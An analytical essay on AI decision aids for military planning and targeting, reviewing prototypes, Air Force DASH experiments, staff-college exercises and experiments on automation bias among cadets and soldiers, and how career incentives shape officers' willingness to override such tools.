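Unlike a targeting program such as Maven, which suggests what to strike, a planning tool suggests what a whole force should do, for example which battalion should cross which bridge and which units should support it. The public evidence on planning tools comes from prototypes, Air Force experiments and staff-college exercises, and none of it compares a tool's forecasts with the result of a real operation.

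### From an order to a ranked list

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how such a tool might work in South Korea's armed forces. A language model extracts the tasks and their purpose from higher headquarters' order. Other software combines maps, weather and sensor reports into a picture of the enemy, and uses enemy doctrine to estimate where unseen units are. The tool then generates friendly courses of action, simulates each against the enemy's most likely plan, and ranks them by probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. The paper presents a design and reports no trial.

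The proposed map of the enemy uses solid lines for units that someone has observed and dashed lines for guesses. A commander who sees only the final probability of success cannot tell how much it depends on guesses. Problems like this are why Park and his colleagues want the tool to explain its results.

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested a working prototype at the US Army Research Laboratory. The user enters the objective, the terrain and the positions of both sides' units, and the system adds extracts from doctrine. Within seconds, a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, returns several options, each with one command for every friendly unit. The user picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language. The test ran in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The enemy mostly moved to fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range, so the test could not show how a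 plan would fare against an enemy that adapted to it.

The game awarded 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It deducted 10 for each friendly unit lost and for retreating over a bridge. This scoring implies that some losses are acceptable, because a unit that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and is then lost still adds 10 points, while a unit that stays safely on the near bank adds nothing.

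The best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, but its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start, whereas the expert and the other programs could adjust throughout. A staff that looked only at the score would have missed the higher losses. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models in military decision-making, warns that optimising purely for enemy casualties or ground gained may repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition.

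### Weights and assumptions about the enemy

In Marine Corps University's teaching text *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander sets the criteria for choosing a plan before the war game starts. These include the amount of risk and the potential for friendly casualties. Someone also has to decide how much weight each criterion gets. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) advises staffs to compare plans on two to four major risks, preferably three. It always gives risks to the mission more weight than risks to the force, but leaves the size of the difference "completely at the planner's discretion".

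That discretion can decide the result. In the Army's usual decision matrix, the staff ranks the plans on each criterion, with 1 as the best, then multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. The plan with the lowest total wins. Captain Jonathan Schropfer showed in the *Army Chemical Review* in 2016 that too large a weight on one criterion cancels out all the others. For example, a staff might compare two plans on three criteria and double the weight of one. A plan that ranks first on that criterion and second on both others scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and its rival scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Staffs break such a tie in favour of the plan that ranks higher on the more important criterion, so the other two criteria have no effect. Ranks also don't show the size of a difference, since a plan drops one rank whether it is expected to cause ten more casualties than its rival or 200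 more.

A tool that works with estimates instead of places avoids this second problem, but it still needs a weight. Take two invented plans and a simple score:

score = probability of success in % − *w* × expected friendly casualties

| | Direct attack | Flanking march |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 80% | 70% |
| Expected friendly casualties | 60 | 20 |
| Score if *w* = 0.1 | 74 | 68 |
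| Score if *w* = 0.25 | 65 | 65 |
| Score if *w* = 0.5 | 50 | 60 |

The weight, *w*, sets how many casualties a plan must avoid to justify a lower chance of success. At 0.1, the staff would give up one percentage point of success only to avoid at least ten casualties. At 0.5, avoiding two is enough. The flanking march gives up ten points to avoid 40 casualties, or one point for every four, so it scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.25.

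If the software comes with a default weight, its developer may have chosen it without any officer discussing it. A planner who prefers the flanking march then appears to be disputing a calculation, although he may accept every estimate in it and only want to give soldiers' lives more weight than the default setting.

Assumptions about the enemy can also reverse a ranking. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group at the Army's Command and General Staff College that gave Anthropic's Claude 40 pieces of intelligence during an exercise. Claude assigned a probability of 60–65% to one enemy plan and 30–35% to another. The students thought it gave too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment, which pointed to the second plan, but they kept its assessment as a contrary view.

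Suppose the enemy has two possible plans, with probabilities of 65% and 35%. A bold friendly plan has a 90% chance of success against the likelier enemy plan but only 40% against the other, while a safer one has a 75% chance against both. A tool that simulates only the most likely enemy plan, as Park and his colleagues propose, would rank the bold plan first. But the bold plan's chance of success, averaged over both enemy plans, is 72.5%, lower than the safer plan's 75%. The 65% is also uncertain, and CSET warns that no system can remove all the uncertainty from a question like "What will the enemy do?"

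### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. Software teams built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight and have far less time than a planning staff.

| | Task | People alone | With tools, or tools alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Identify possible actions | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
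| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | Produce courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

In DASH 1, the tools made about as many errors as people did, according to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them. Practice could therefore explain part of the improvement, though probably not all of the sevenfold gain in speed.

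Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force judged the software to be as accurate as people. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the project says that not all of the machine's options were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

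Subtle errors take time to find. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, an hour's output of 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. If an officer needed a minute to check each solution, reviewing them all would take 100 hours.

The DASH 3 result is the most striking and the easiest to misread. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* compares the best tool's 97% with people's typical performance of 48%. Neither that account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives the other tools' scores or says how many plans the Air Force judged.

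Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. Some participants were junior, and one had no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the winning tool's developers had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text for it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing options was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

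The simulation also did not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of mistake seen in DASH 2. A workable plan can still carry an unacceptable risk, and the published results do not show how many casualties the plans would have led to or how often operators rejected a bad one. One lieutenant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust, which is reasonable if she then fixed the remaining 20%.

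### Language models in staff-college exercises

Instructors and students at the Command and General Staff College used a language model to judge the outcome of each turn in a war game. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that detailed instructions consistently produced results that favoured friendly forces, and officers often had to correct them. The staff found the results from shorter instructions more realistic.

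In one turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model calculated that the battalion would keep 75% of its strength and reduce the enemy to 40%. The staff thought this too optimistic until the model's explanation showed that the calculation assumed fully effective artillery and air support. When they made both less effective, the battalion's calculated strength fell to 55%.

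The team concluded that the exchange had exposed a hidden assumption of their own, which is fair. They also concluded that the model's reasoning had been sound, but the rerun showed only that the result responded sensibly to its inputs. Nobody had an independent estimate of the losses the battalion would have taken, so the officers' first instinct may have been right.

At the Army War College in July 2025, a team in a Pacific war game asked a tool based on GPT-4o for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the problem about 30 minutes into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o is also an old model,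 and a newer one might not make this mistake. But a team would have more reason to defer to a more reliable tool, including when it was wrong.

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College were less captivated. A small number had access to a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) found from surveys and usage records that the students used it mostly in mission analysis, near the start of the process. Later they often talked to each other instead. An artillery officer was keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. This is a sensible way to learn the basics, but he was relying on the tool where he was least able to spot its mistakes, and at a stage the rest of the plan builds on.

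Chapa and Cantu want to require planning teams to use AI outputs at set points, including when they compare plans and assess risk. This would give more students practice with the tool. It could also mean that officers have to explain why they ignored the tool, whereas now they can just ask a colleague instead.

### Too cautious or too confident

Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Army officer Antonio Salinas and historian David Gioe fear that decision aids will discourage audacity. If the aids consistently favour plans likely to succeed with few losses, commanders may find it psychologically and professionally harder to override them. An inquiry into a failed operation could cite the aid's probabilities against the commander who ignored them. They argue that, over time, this could change what an organisation regards as reasonable risk.

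They support this with historical examples. At Marathon in 490 BC, about 10,000 Athenians and allies left high ground to charge more than 20,000 Persians, and won. Salinas and Gioe think any AI tool would have advised against the charge. They acknowledge that such examples suffer from survivorship bias, because bold plans also failed at Gallipoli and in Operation Market Garden. In their account of D-Day, Eisenhower went ahead because Atlantic weather data showed a 36-hour break in the storm that German forecasters could not see. A tool with the same data might have recommended the invasion, which counts against their argument, and Salinas and Gioe accept that better information can make commanders bolder.

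There is a technical reason to expect conventional plans from these tools. Park and his colleagues would train their simulation on plans chosen with the help of doctrine, tactical discussion and past battles. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) claimed "human-like quality" for an earlier tool's plans, which suggests that they closely resembled the plans officers already write. Conventional plans need not be cautious, however, since doctrine includes the frontal attack. According to *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002), an Army experiment with a brigade planning aid "dispelled concerns" about harm to the creative side of war, but one trial of a 2002 prototype is weak evidence about language models.

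The opposite danger is that a tool makes a gamble look like a calculated risk. This can happen even if its estimates are right on average, because the tool is likely to have overestimated the top-ranked plan's chance of success. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose every plan's true chance of success is 60%, and the tool's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

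| Plans generated | Average estimate for the top-ranked plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 85% |

A commander who insists on at least a 75% chance of success would usually turn down a single plan of this kind. He would accept the top-ranked of ten such plans about half the time, and the top-ranked of 100 almost always. His standard is the same, but he is now taking a 40% risk of failure that he used to refuse. Real plans differ in quality, so the top-ranked one is usually a sensible choice, but its estimated chance of success is still likely to be too high.

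The exercises offer a little more support for this second worry. The model at the Command and General Staff College favoured friendly forces when it had detailed instructions. In another War College exercise, on a Chinese cyber-attack, students chose a policy far less aggressive than the one the machine first recommended. Both are single cases. None of these trials compared the risks that similar staffs accepted on the same mission with and without a tool, which would be the obvious way to test either claim.

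### The triage trap

Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that AI tools can determine which options reach a commander, so that the commander approves the one option shown rather than choosing among several.

He distinguishes the triage trap, in which the other targets never appear, from automation bias, in which the officer can at least see them. Training officers to be sceptical can help against automation bias, but it does not reveal what the software left out.

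The weighting example shows how this could happen in planning. If the tool uses a weight of 0.1 and displays only the top-scoring plan, the commander sees a direct attack with 60 expected casualties. He doesn't learn that he could avoid 40 of them by accepting a chance of success ten percentage points lower. He can still override the tool by rejecting the plan, but that leaves him without one, whereas a commander who rejects a proposed strike has the clear alternative of not striking.

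Commanders can miss options even when a tool produces hundreds for each problem, as the tools in DASH 2 did. No commander can read 300 solutions, so the more a tool generates, the more somebody or something has to discard. Human staffs also narrow the choice. Brender complains that they are used to preparing the one plan the commander wants "with two throwaways". But the commander can ask a human staff what else they considered, whereas if software discarded the alternatives, there may be no one in the room who knows what they were.

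Talbert's example comes from a training exercise in which software monitored hotel cameras for a role-player. The man left by a side exit with his head down, in a simple disguise, and the software gave that camera low priority. After another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the man's uneven walk. Talbert offers this only as an illustration of his argument. The analyst caught the software's mistake because he had a separate clue and the original video, but a commander with only a ranked list of options has neither.

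### What the remedies would cost

Talbert mainly proposes that doctrine specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. This is his only proposal that deals directly with missing options. However, a tool could satisfy such a rule with throwaway options, such as three versions of the same attack. It would be more useful to show the plan that would rank first if the criteria were weighted differently, and the weight at which the ranking changes.

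He also proposes safeguards for the people who review what the system shows:

- **Separate finding from approving.** The person who locates a target should not authorise the strike. This needs more staff and takes longer, and the second person may see the same shortened list.
- **Hide the confidence score at first.** The analyst records a judgement before seeing the number. This should reduce anchoring on the score, but the fact that the system recommended the target is still visible.
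- **Require a one-sentence reason.** An officer says why this target meets the criteria now. He can do this without considering any other target, so it would help more to ask why he prefers it to the next-best option.

Spending 30 seconds on a sentence would use up a fifth of the planner's time at the 2.4 minutes per target implied by Palantir's claim about planning for Iran. Talbert accepts that officers under pressure will find ways around such rules or comply mechanically, and that some rules must be set aside in missile defence. He reports no trial of the safeguards, so their benefits and drawbacks are both uncertain.

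Wilcox and Metcalf advise people to think about a problem before putting it to a machine, so that they have their own ideas to compare with its answer. Planning staffs usually have time for this simpler precaution. A brigade staff described by the Modern War Institute went further and did the planning itself. Its officers talked through their plan for 20 minutes in front of a map, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. By then they were in the twelfth hour of planning, so the tool saved them some writing but not the work of finding and comparing options, where the DASH tools were fastest.

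## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and pilots

A staff-college exercise shows how officers used a tool, but not how they would have treated the same advice from a colleague. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning people to get advice from a machine or a human. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that much of the earlier research on automation bias covered only pilots and aviation, or small American samples. Newer experiments have tested cadets, officer trainees and serving soldiers.

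### Spotting aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn's own experiment used civilians. In 2022 they tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

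In each test round the participant gave an answer. In about eight rounds in nine, the participant then received advice and could keep or change the answer. In the other rounds the first answer was final. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

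Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the picture was hard to read and when they had done badly in the practice rounds. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right. But when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, even the best performers changed their answers about 24% of the time.

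Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it in one index, and estimated that the chance of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. They relate this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

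If soldiers respond the same way, a short briefing on AI could make a unit more dependent on its tools, and only longer training would reverse this. But the survey compared different people at one point in time and did not train anyone, and its statistical models predicted individual answers poorly. Changing an answer can also improve it. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those who knew little about AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most.

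### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

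| Source of the advice | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They treated AI and human advice almost alike, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a well-tested source as when it came from an untested one. The young civilians made no significant distinction between AI and human advice or between well-tested and untested sources.

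The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that their trust was well calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is the only information available. In this experiment, however, chance decided whether the advice was right, so the description had no connection with accuracy. A supplier's description of a real tool could also lead people to follow its advice more often without the advice being any better.

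The paper's descriptive tables give higher rates of changed answers, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain the difference. Counting the rounds without advice as unchanged answers would lower the cadets' rate only to about 12%. In both groups, the lower rate is about half the higher one. One guess is that the lower rates count only the changes made in half of the rounds, such as those with wrong advice, but divide them by all the rounds. With either set of figures, the cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public.

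### How often wrong advice misled them

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only where the advice came from an AI, and only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They recorded automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, and algorithm aversion when a participant did not follow correct advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
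|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion, share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures for automation bias understate the danger because the advice was right in about half of the rounds they cover, and nobody could make the error in those rounds. In a separate analysis of the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that it misled cadets 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2% of the time. The cadets' rate is uncertain because they made only 20 such errors, but its 95% confidence interval (4.4% to 12.1%) does not overlap with the public's (15.0% to 21.3%).

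The figures for algorithm aversion are probably far too high. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds would be counted as averse to the algorithm.

If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, and cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were in practice, good advice contradicted a cadet in only about 59 rounds, or 11% of the total. Time pressure probably made the first answers worse, but even if the cadets had been guessing, the share could not have been much above 25%.

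Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. This leaves little support for their findings that aversion was much more common than automation bias and that cadets were as averse as civilians.

### Whether training made the difference

Before receiving any advice, cadets averaged 77% in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Because the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, they had less reason to accept a correction.

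Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI, and the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower. The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and on high-stakes decisions may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

Their own results give little support to the part about AI teaching. If knowing more about AI protected people from bad advice, the background index should have predicted who made errors, but it did not. The analysis may have missed a real effect, because it looked for a steady rise or fall and the nine-country survey had found a curve. But general military training, or the kind of student who gets into West Point, would explain the result equally well. The analysis also did not account for nationality, although the comparison group came from nine countries.

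Cadets resisted advice from human analysts as much as advice from AI, so scepticism about AI cannot explain why they changed their answers so seldom. They were more sceptical of AI than the public, however. Cadets who disagreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, whereas among the public those who agreed were ahead by about 27.

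The three-year gap between the surveys is another weakness, because the public took the test before the release of ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues reasonably reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. They also doubt that the average person's understanding of AI has changed much, yet they attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of tools like ChatGPT since 2022. Repeating the test on a new group of young civilians would show fairly cheaply whether the gap affected the results.

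Even if West Point's training did make the difference, most soldiers have not had it. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that it was "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services.

### Israeli soldiers and a copy of a targeting aid

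*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested a task closer to approving a real air strike than identifying a drawing of an aircraft. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision aid used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the aid or human officers. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers had thought soldiers might either defer to a machine that seemed objective or prefer people because it was unclear who would answer for the machine's mistakes.

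The soldiers were less willing to approve a strike based on information from the aid than from a human officer, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

The abstract calls this "strong evidence" of algorithm aversion but does not give the size of the gap. In samples this large, even a modest gap can produce strong statistical evidence. If each experiment split about 1,000 people into two equal groups, a gap of about six percentage points in the approval rate would be statistically significant.

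Shereshevsky writes that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison shows that participants trusted the aid less than they trusted people, but they may still have trusted both too much. For example, if half of the proposed strikes deserve approval, and soldiers approve 70% of the analysts' proposals and 60% of the aid's, they are warier of the aid but still wrongly approve at least one in ten of its proposals.

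Such wariness also does not necessarily reduce the number of strikes. At the same invented rates, soldiers would approve 70 of 100 strikes proposed by analysts and 600 of 1,000 proposed by a faster machine.

### What extra detail does

When the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reposted the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a reader who cited the paper's figures commented that the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each scenario. If that is right, the amount of detail differed between the two experiments and not between people in the same one, so other differences between the two groups of soldiers could also have helped to close the gap. The same reader noted that men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, so the mix of people in each group could matter.

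According to the abstract, the detail also made participants evaluate the aid's recommendations more thoughtfully. This would be valuable if it helped them reject bad recommendations as well as accept good ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation bias research which found that the most effective designs push people to check the machine's output themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Three source details in a strike file would have helped little at Minab if all three had come from the same outdated record.

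### Australian trainees and the shooting videos

In an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, Dobos and colleagues discuss two opposing predictions about soldiers who fight with decision aids. Optimists expect fewer of the mistakes that people make when they are short of information and time. Pessimists expect soldiers to take less care if they can blame a machine. They also worry about "moral deskilling", a longer-term danger that the philosopher Shannon Vallor has described, in which soldiers who leave hard judgements to a machine may gradually lose the ability to make them.

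Dobos and colleagues had 81 Australian officer trainees watch videos and decide whether to shoot. AI labels made no detectable difference to their decisions, so the results supported neither prediction.

However, the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect. If each trainee in two groups of 40 had made one decision, and the labels had cut wrong decisions from 20% to 10%, the experimenters would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Using several videos per trainee would improve the odds, but probably not enough to detect a small effect. Moral deskilling, if it happens, would also take much longer than one session to appear.

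### Why the results differ

The experiments gave participants different amounts of evidence of their own and compared different things.

| Experiment | What participants could see for themselves | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | A partly hidden aircraft and a guide | AI or human advice, tested or untested | Cadets responded to stated testing, not to the source |
| *Black Box Warfare* | A file of intelligence | AI or human intelligence | Fewer approvals for AI, unless the file had more detail |
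| Australian Army Research Centre | A video of the scene | AI labels or none | No detectable difference |

A trainee watching a video can judge whether someone is holding a weapon, so a label may add little. The Israeli participants could not see the target and had to decide how far to trust whoever had compiled the file, so they had more reason to care whether it was a person or a machine. More detail gave them something to judge besides the source, which would also explain why it reduced the difference.

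The stakes probably mattered too. The aircraft task described no victims of a wrong answer, whereas the Israeli scenarios included the expected harm to civilians. The preference for human intelligence was strongest where that harm was high. Shereshevsky cites earlier research suggesting that people become reluctant to rely on machines when a decision is risky. It is less clear whether this reluctance would last in a war in which soldiers approved such strikes every day.

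Few cadets followed bad advice, possibly because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. Talbert similarly proposes that analysts record their own judgement first. An officer who works through a list that software has already drawn up has no first answer to defend. The low error rate may therefore be due as much to the procedure as to the cadets, and wrong advice could mislead the same people more often if they saw it before answering.

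The Israeli result is hard to reconcile with the 20-second checks one officer described in Gaza. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them, which may be part of the explanation. A soldier can also distrust a machine in an experiment and still follow its output on duty if his commanders have approved it. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams in a laboratory to see what happens when official procedures call for too much trust in an algorithm.

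### What a short test leaves out

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, so they had no time to get used to the aid. Its advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas an aid in military service would presumably be right far more often. According to a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues quote, people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a tool perform well for six months may therefore be more easily misled by it than a cadet using it for the first time.

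To test for such a change, experimenters could follow real staffs for months and plant a few wrong recommendations among the genuine ones. They would need about 200 planted errors at the start and another 200 at the end to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share that staffs accept. If one in 100 recommendations were planted, a staff that handles 1,000 a month would see ten planted errors a month. The experiment would therefore need about 20 staffs, each tested for a month at the start and a month at the end, and more if people in the same staff tend to make the same mistakes. It would also have to take place in training, since nobody could plant false targets in a real campaign.

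The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because when cadets received no advice, the survey moved on without letting them reconsider. Yet officials described this kind of error after the Minab strike.

Disagreeing with the machine had no consequences at work in any of these experiments. No superior was watching, no log recorded who had overridden the advice, and no promotion depended on the answer. The cadets earned their bonus points for finishing the survey, whether or not they followed the advice.

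## What it can cost a career to overrule a tool

Unlike the cadets and soldiers in the experiments, a staff officer who rejects a machine's advice may have to explain himself to the people who wanted the target or the plan, and one of them may write his next evaluation. A simple model shows how this could change his decisions even if he makes no mistakes in judging the tool's advice.

### When overriding is the safer choice

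Suppose an officer thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. Let *O* be the blame he can expect for a mistaken override, when the tool was right, and *A* the blame for a mistaken acceptance, when it was wrong. His expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *O* if he overrides and *p* × *A* if he accepts. Overriding is therefore safer for him only if:

*p* > *O* / (*A* + *O*)

If an officer would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the tool and for wrongly accepting its advice, his threshold for overriding is 0.5, so he can do what he thinks is more likely to be right. If a wrong override would bring five times as much blame, the threshold rises to 0.83. An officer who is 70% sure that the tool is wrong will then accept its advice to protect himself. In the records, he looks the same as a colleague with automation bias, although he doesn't believe the tool.

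The ratio can also reverse after a strike on a school or hospital has been in the news for weeks. Superiors might then punish a mistaken acceptance five times as severely as a mistaken override. The threshold for overriding would fall to a 17% chance that the tool is wrong, so the officer would reject advice he thinks is 80% likely to be right.

The table shows the effect on 100 disputed recommendations. It assumes that the officer's doubts are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and are accurate on average.

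| Blame | Overrides if doubt exceeds | Overrides | Mistaken overrides | Mistaken acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *O* is five times *A* | 83% | 17 | 1 | 35 |
| Equal | 50% | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| *A* is five times *O* | 17% | 83 | 35 | 1 |

Either unequal ratio of blame produces 36 mistakes, compared with 25 when blame is equal. So if the two kinds of mistake do equal harm, the reversed ratio causes far too many overrides.

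Wrongly following the tool and wrongly overriding it often do unequal harm, however. If hitting a civilian building is 19 times as bad as sparing a military one, an officer should refuse whenever he sees more than a 5% chance that the building is civilian. Even the officer who fears a scandal, who refuses only above 17%, would then override too seldom. When troops under fire need air support, a mistaken refusal might be the worse error. Blame therefore encourages good decisions only if it is roughly in proportion to the harm each error does.

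### Trouble that comes either way

So far the officer suffers only if he turns out to be wrong. In practice, an override often causes trouble before anyone knows whether it was right. The lieutenant in Vietnam who lowered his hamlets' grades had to answer to several colonels, although the attack that prompted him was real. If *c* is this fixed cost, the condition becomes:

*p* > (*O* + *c*) / (*A* + *O*)

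If *O* and *A* are both 1 and *c* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. Once *c* is as large as *A*, the threshold reaches 1, and an officer who cares only about his own position will accept advice he knows is wrong.

Blame also depends on someone noticing the mistake. A refused strike leaves no outcome to check, so *O* could be close to zero. But wrongful strikes can go unnoticed too. Suppose that a wrongful strike has a one in ten chance of being discovered and brings ten units of blame if it is, while refusing a strike always brings half a unit of trouble. The expected blame for a wrongful strike is then one unit, so refusing protects the officer only if he thinks the strike is more than 50% likely to be wrongful. If investigators uncovered every wrongful strike, that threshold would drop to 5%. Investigating strikes can therefore encourage overrides even if superiors punish mistakes no more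 severely.

### What officers say about candour

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, thinks that accepting a tool's advice is usually safer for a career than overruling it. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he argues that a commander who errs by trusting his own judgement may look negligent, while one who errs by following an AI can say that he used the most advanced tool available. The AI could become "a shield against personal accountability". This is plausible, but Hay offers no data on how superiors have treated either kind of commander.

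There is more evidence on what happens to officers who give unwelcome answers in general. In Kinnard's survey of generals who served in Vietnam, one wrote that commanders had made false reports to keep their commands. Wong and Gerras describe a similar pressure in peacetime paperwork in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). They talked with scores of American officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, about how units cope with more requirements than they can meet. By one earlier count, company commanders had to fit 297 days of compulsory training into 256 available days.

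Units rarely felt able to report that they had not finished, so they reported that they had. In one squad, the best student took an online course nine times so that everyone would have a certificate. An officer explained that a commander who honestly reported 85% would stand out because all the others had reported 100%. Another said of an officer who told the truth among competitors, "He exposed himself." *Lying to Ourselves*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the study, says that such honesty "may also destroy a career".

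An officer who overrides a tool may stand out in the same way if his colleagues nearly always accept its output. But Wong and Gerras don't count how many officers lied or how many suffered for telling the truth, and they did not study decision aids. Some of the officers in their study took more care over reports they considered important. One said that people sent timely and accurate reports when troops were in contact with the enemy or needed a casualty evacuated. Officers might take a decision to kill someone as seriously, even if they invent training records.

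Some companies were less careful in combat and fired back at enemy mortars or rockets without an accurate location. People in their battalion knew but said nothing. The officer who described this called it "the norm". He added that the companies were in a remote area where they were unlikely to hit civilians, which may be why the practice came to seem acceptable.

The evaluation system gives officers little chance to explain an unusual decision. An officer's rater is supposed to counsel him in the first 30 days and every quarter after that, and three people confirm on a form that the sessions took place. Wong and Gerras found that the quarterly sessions were extremely rare and that inventing the dates was normal. An officer who had a good reason for an override may therefore never discuss it with his rater.

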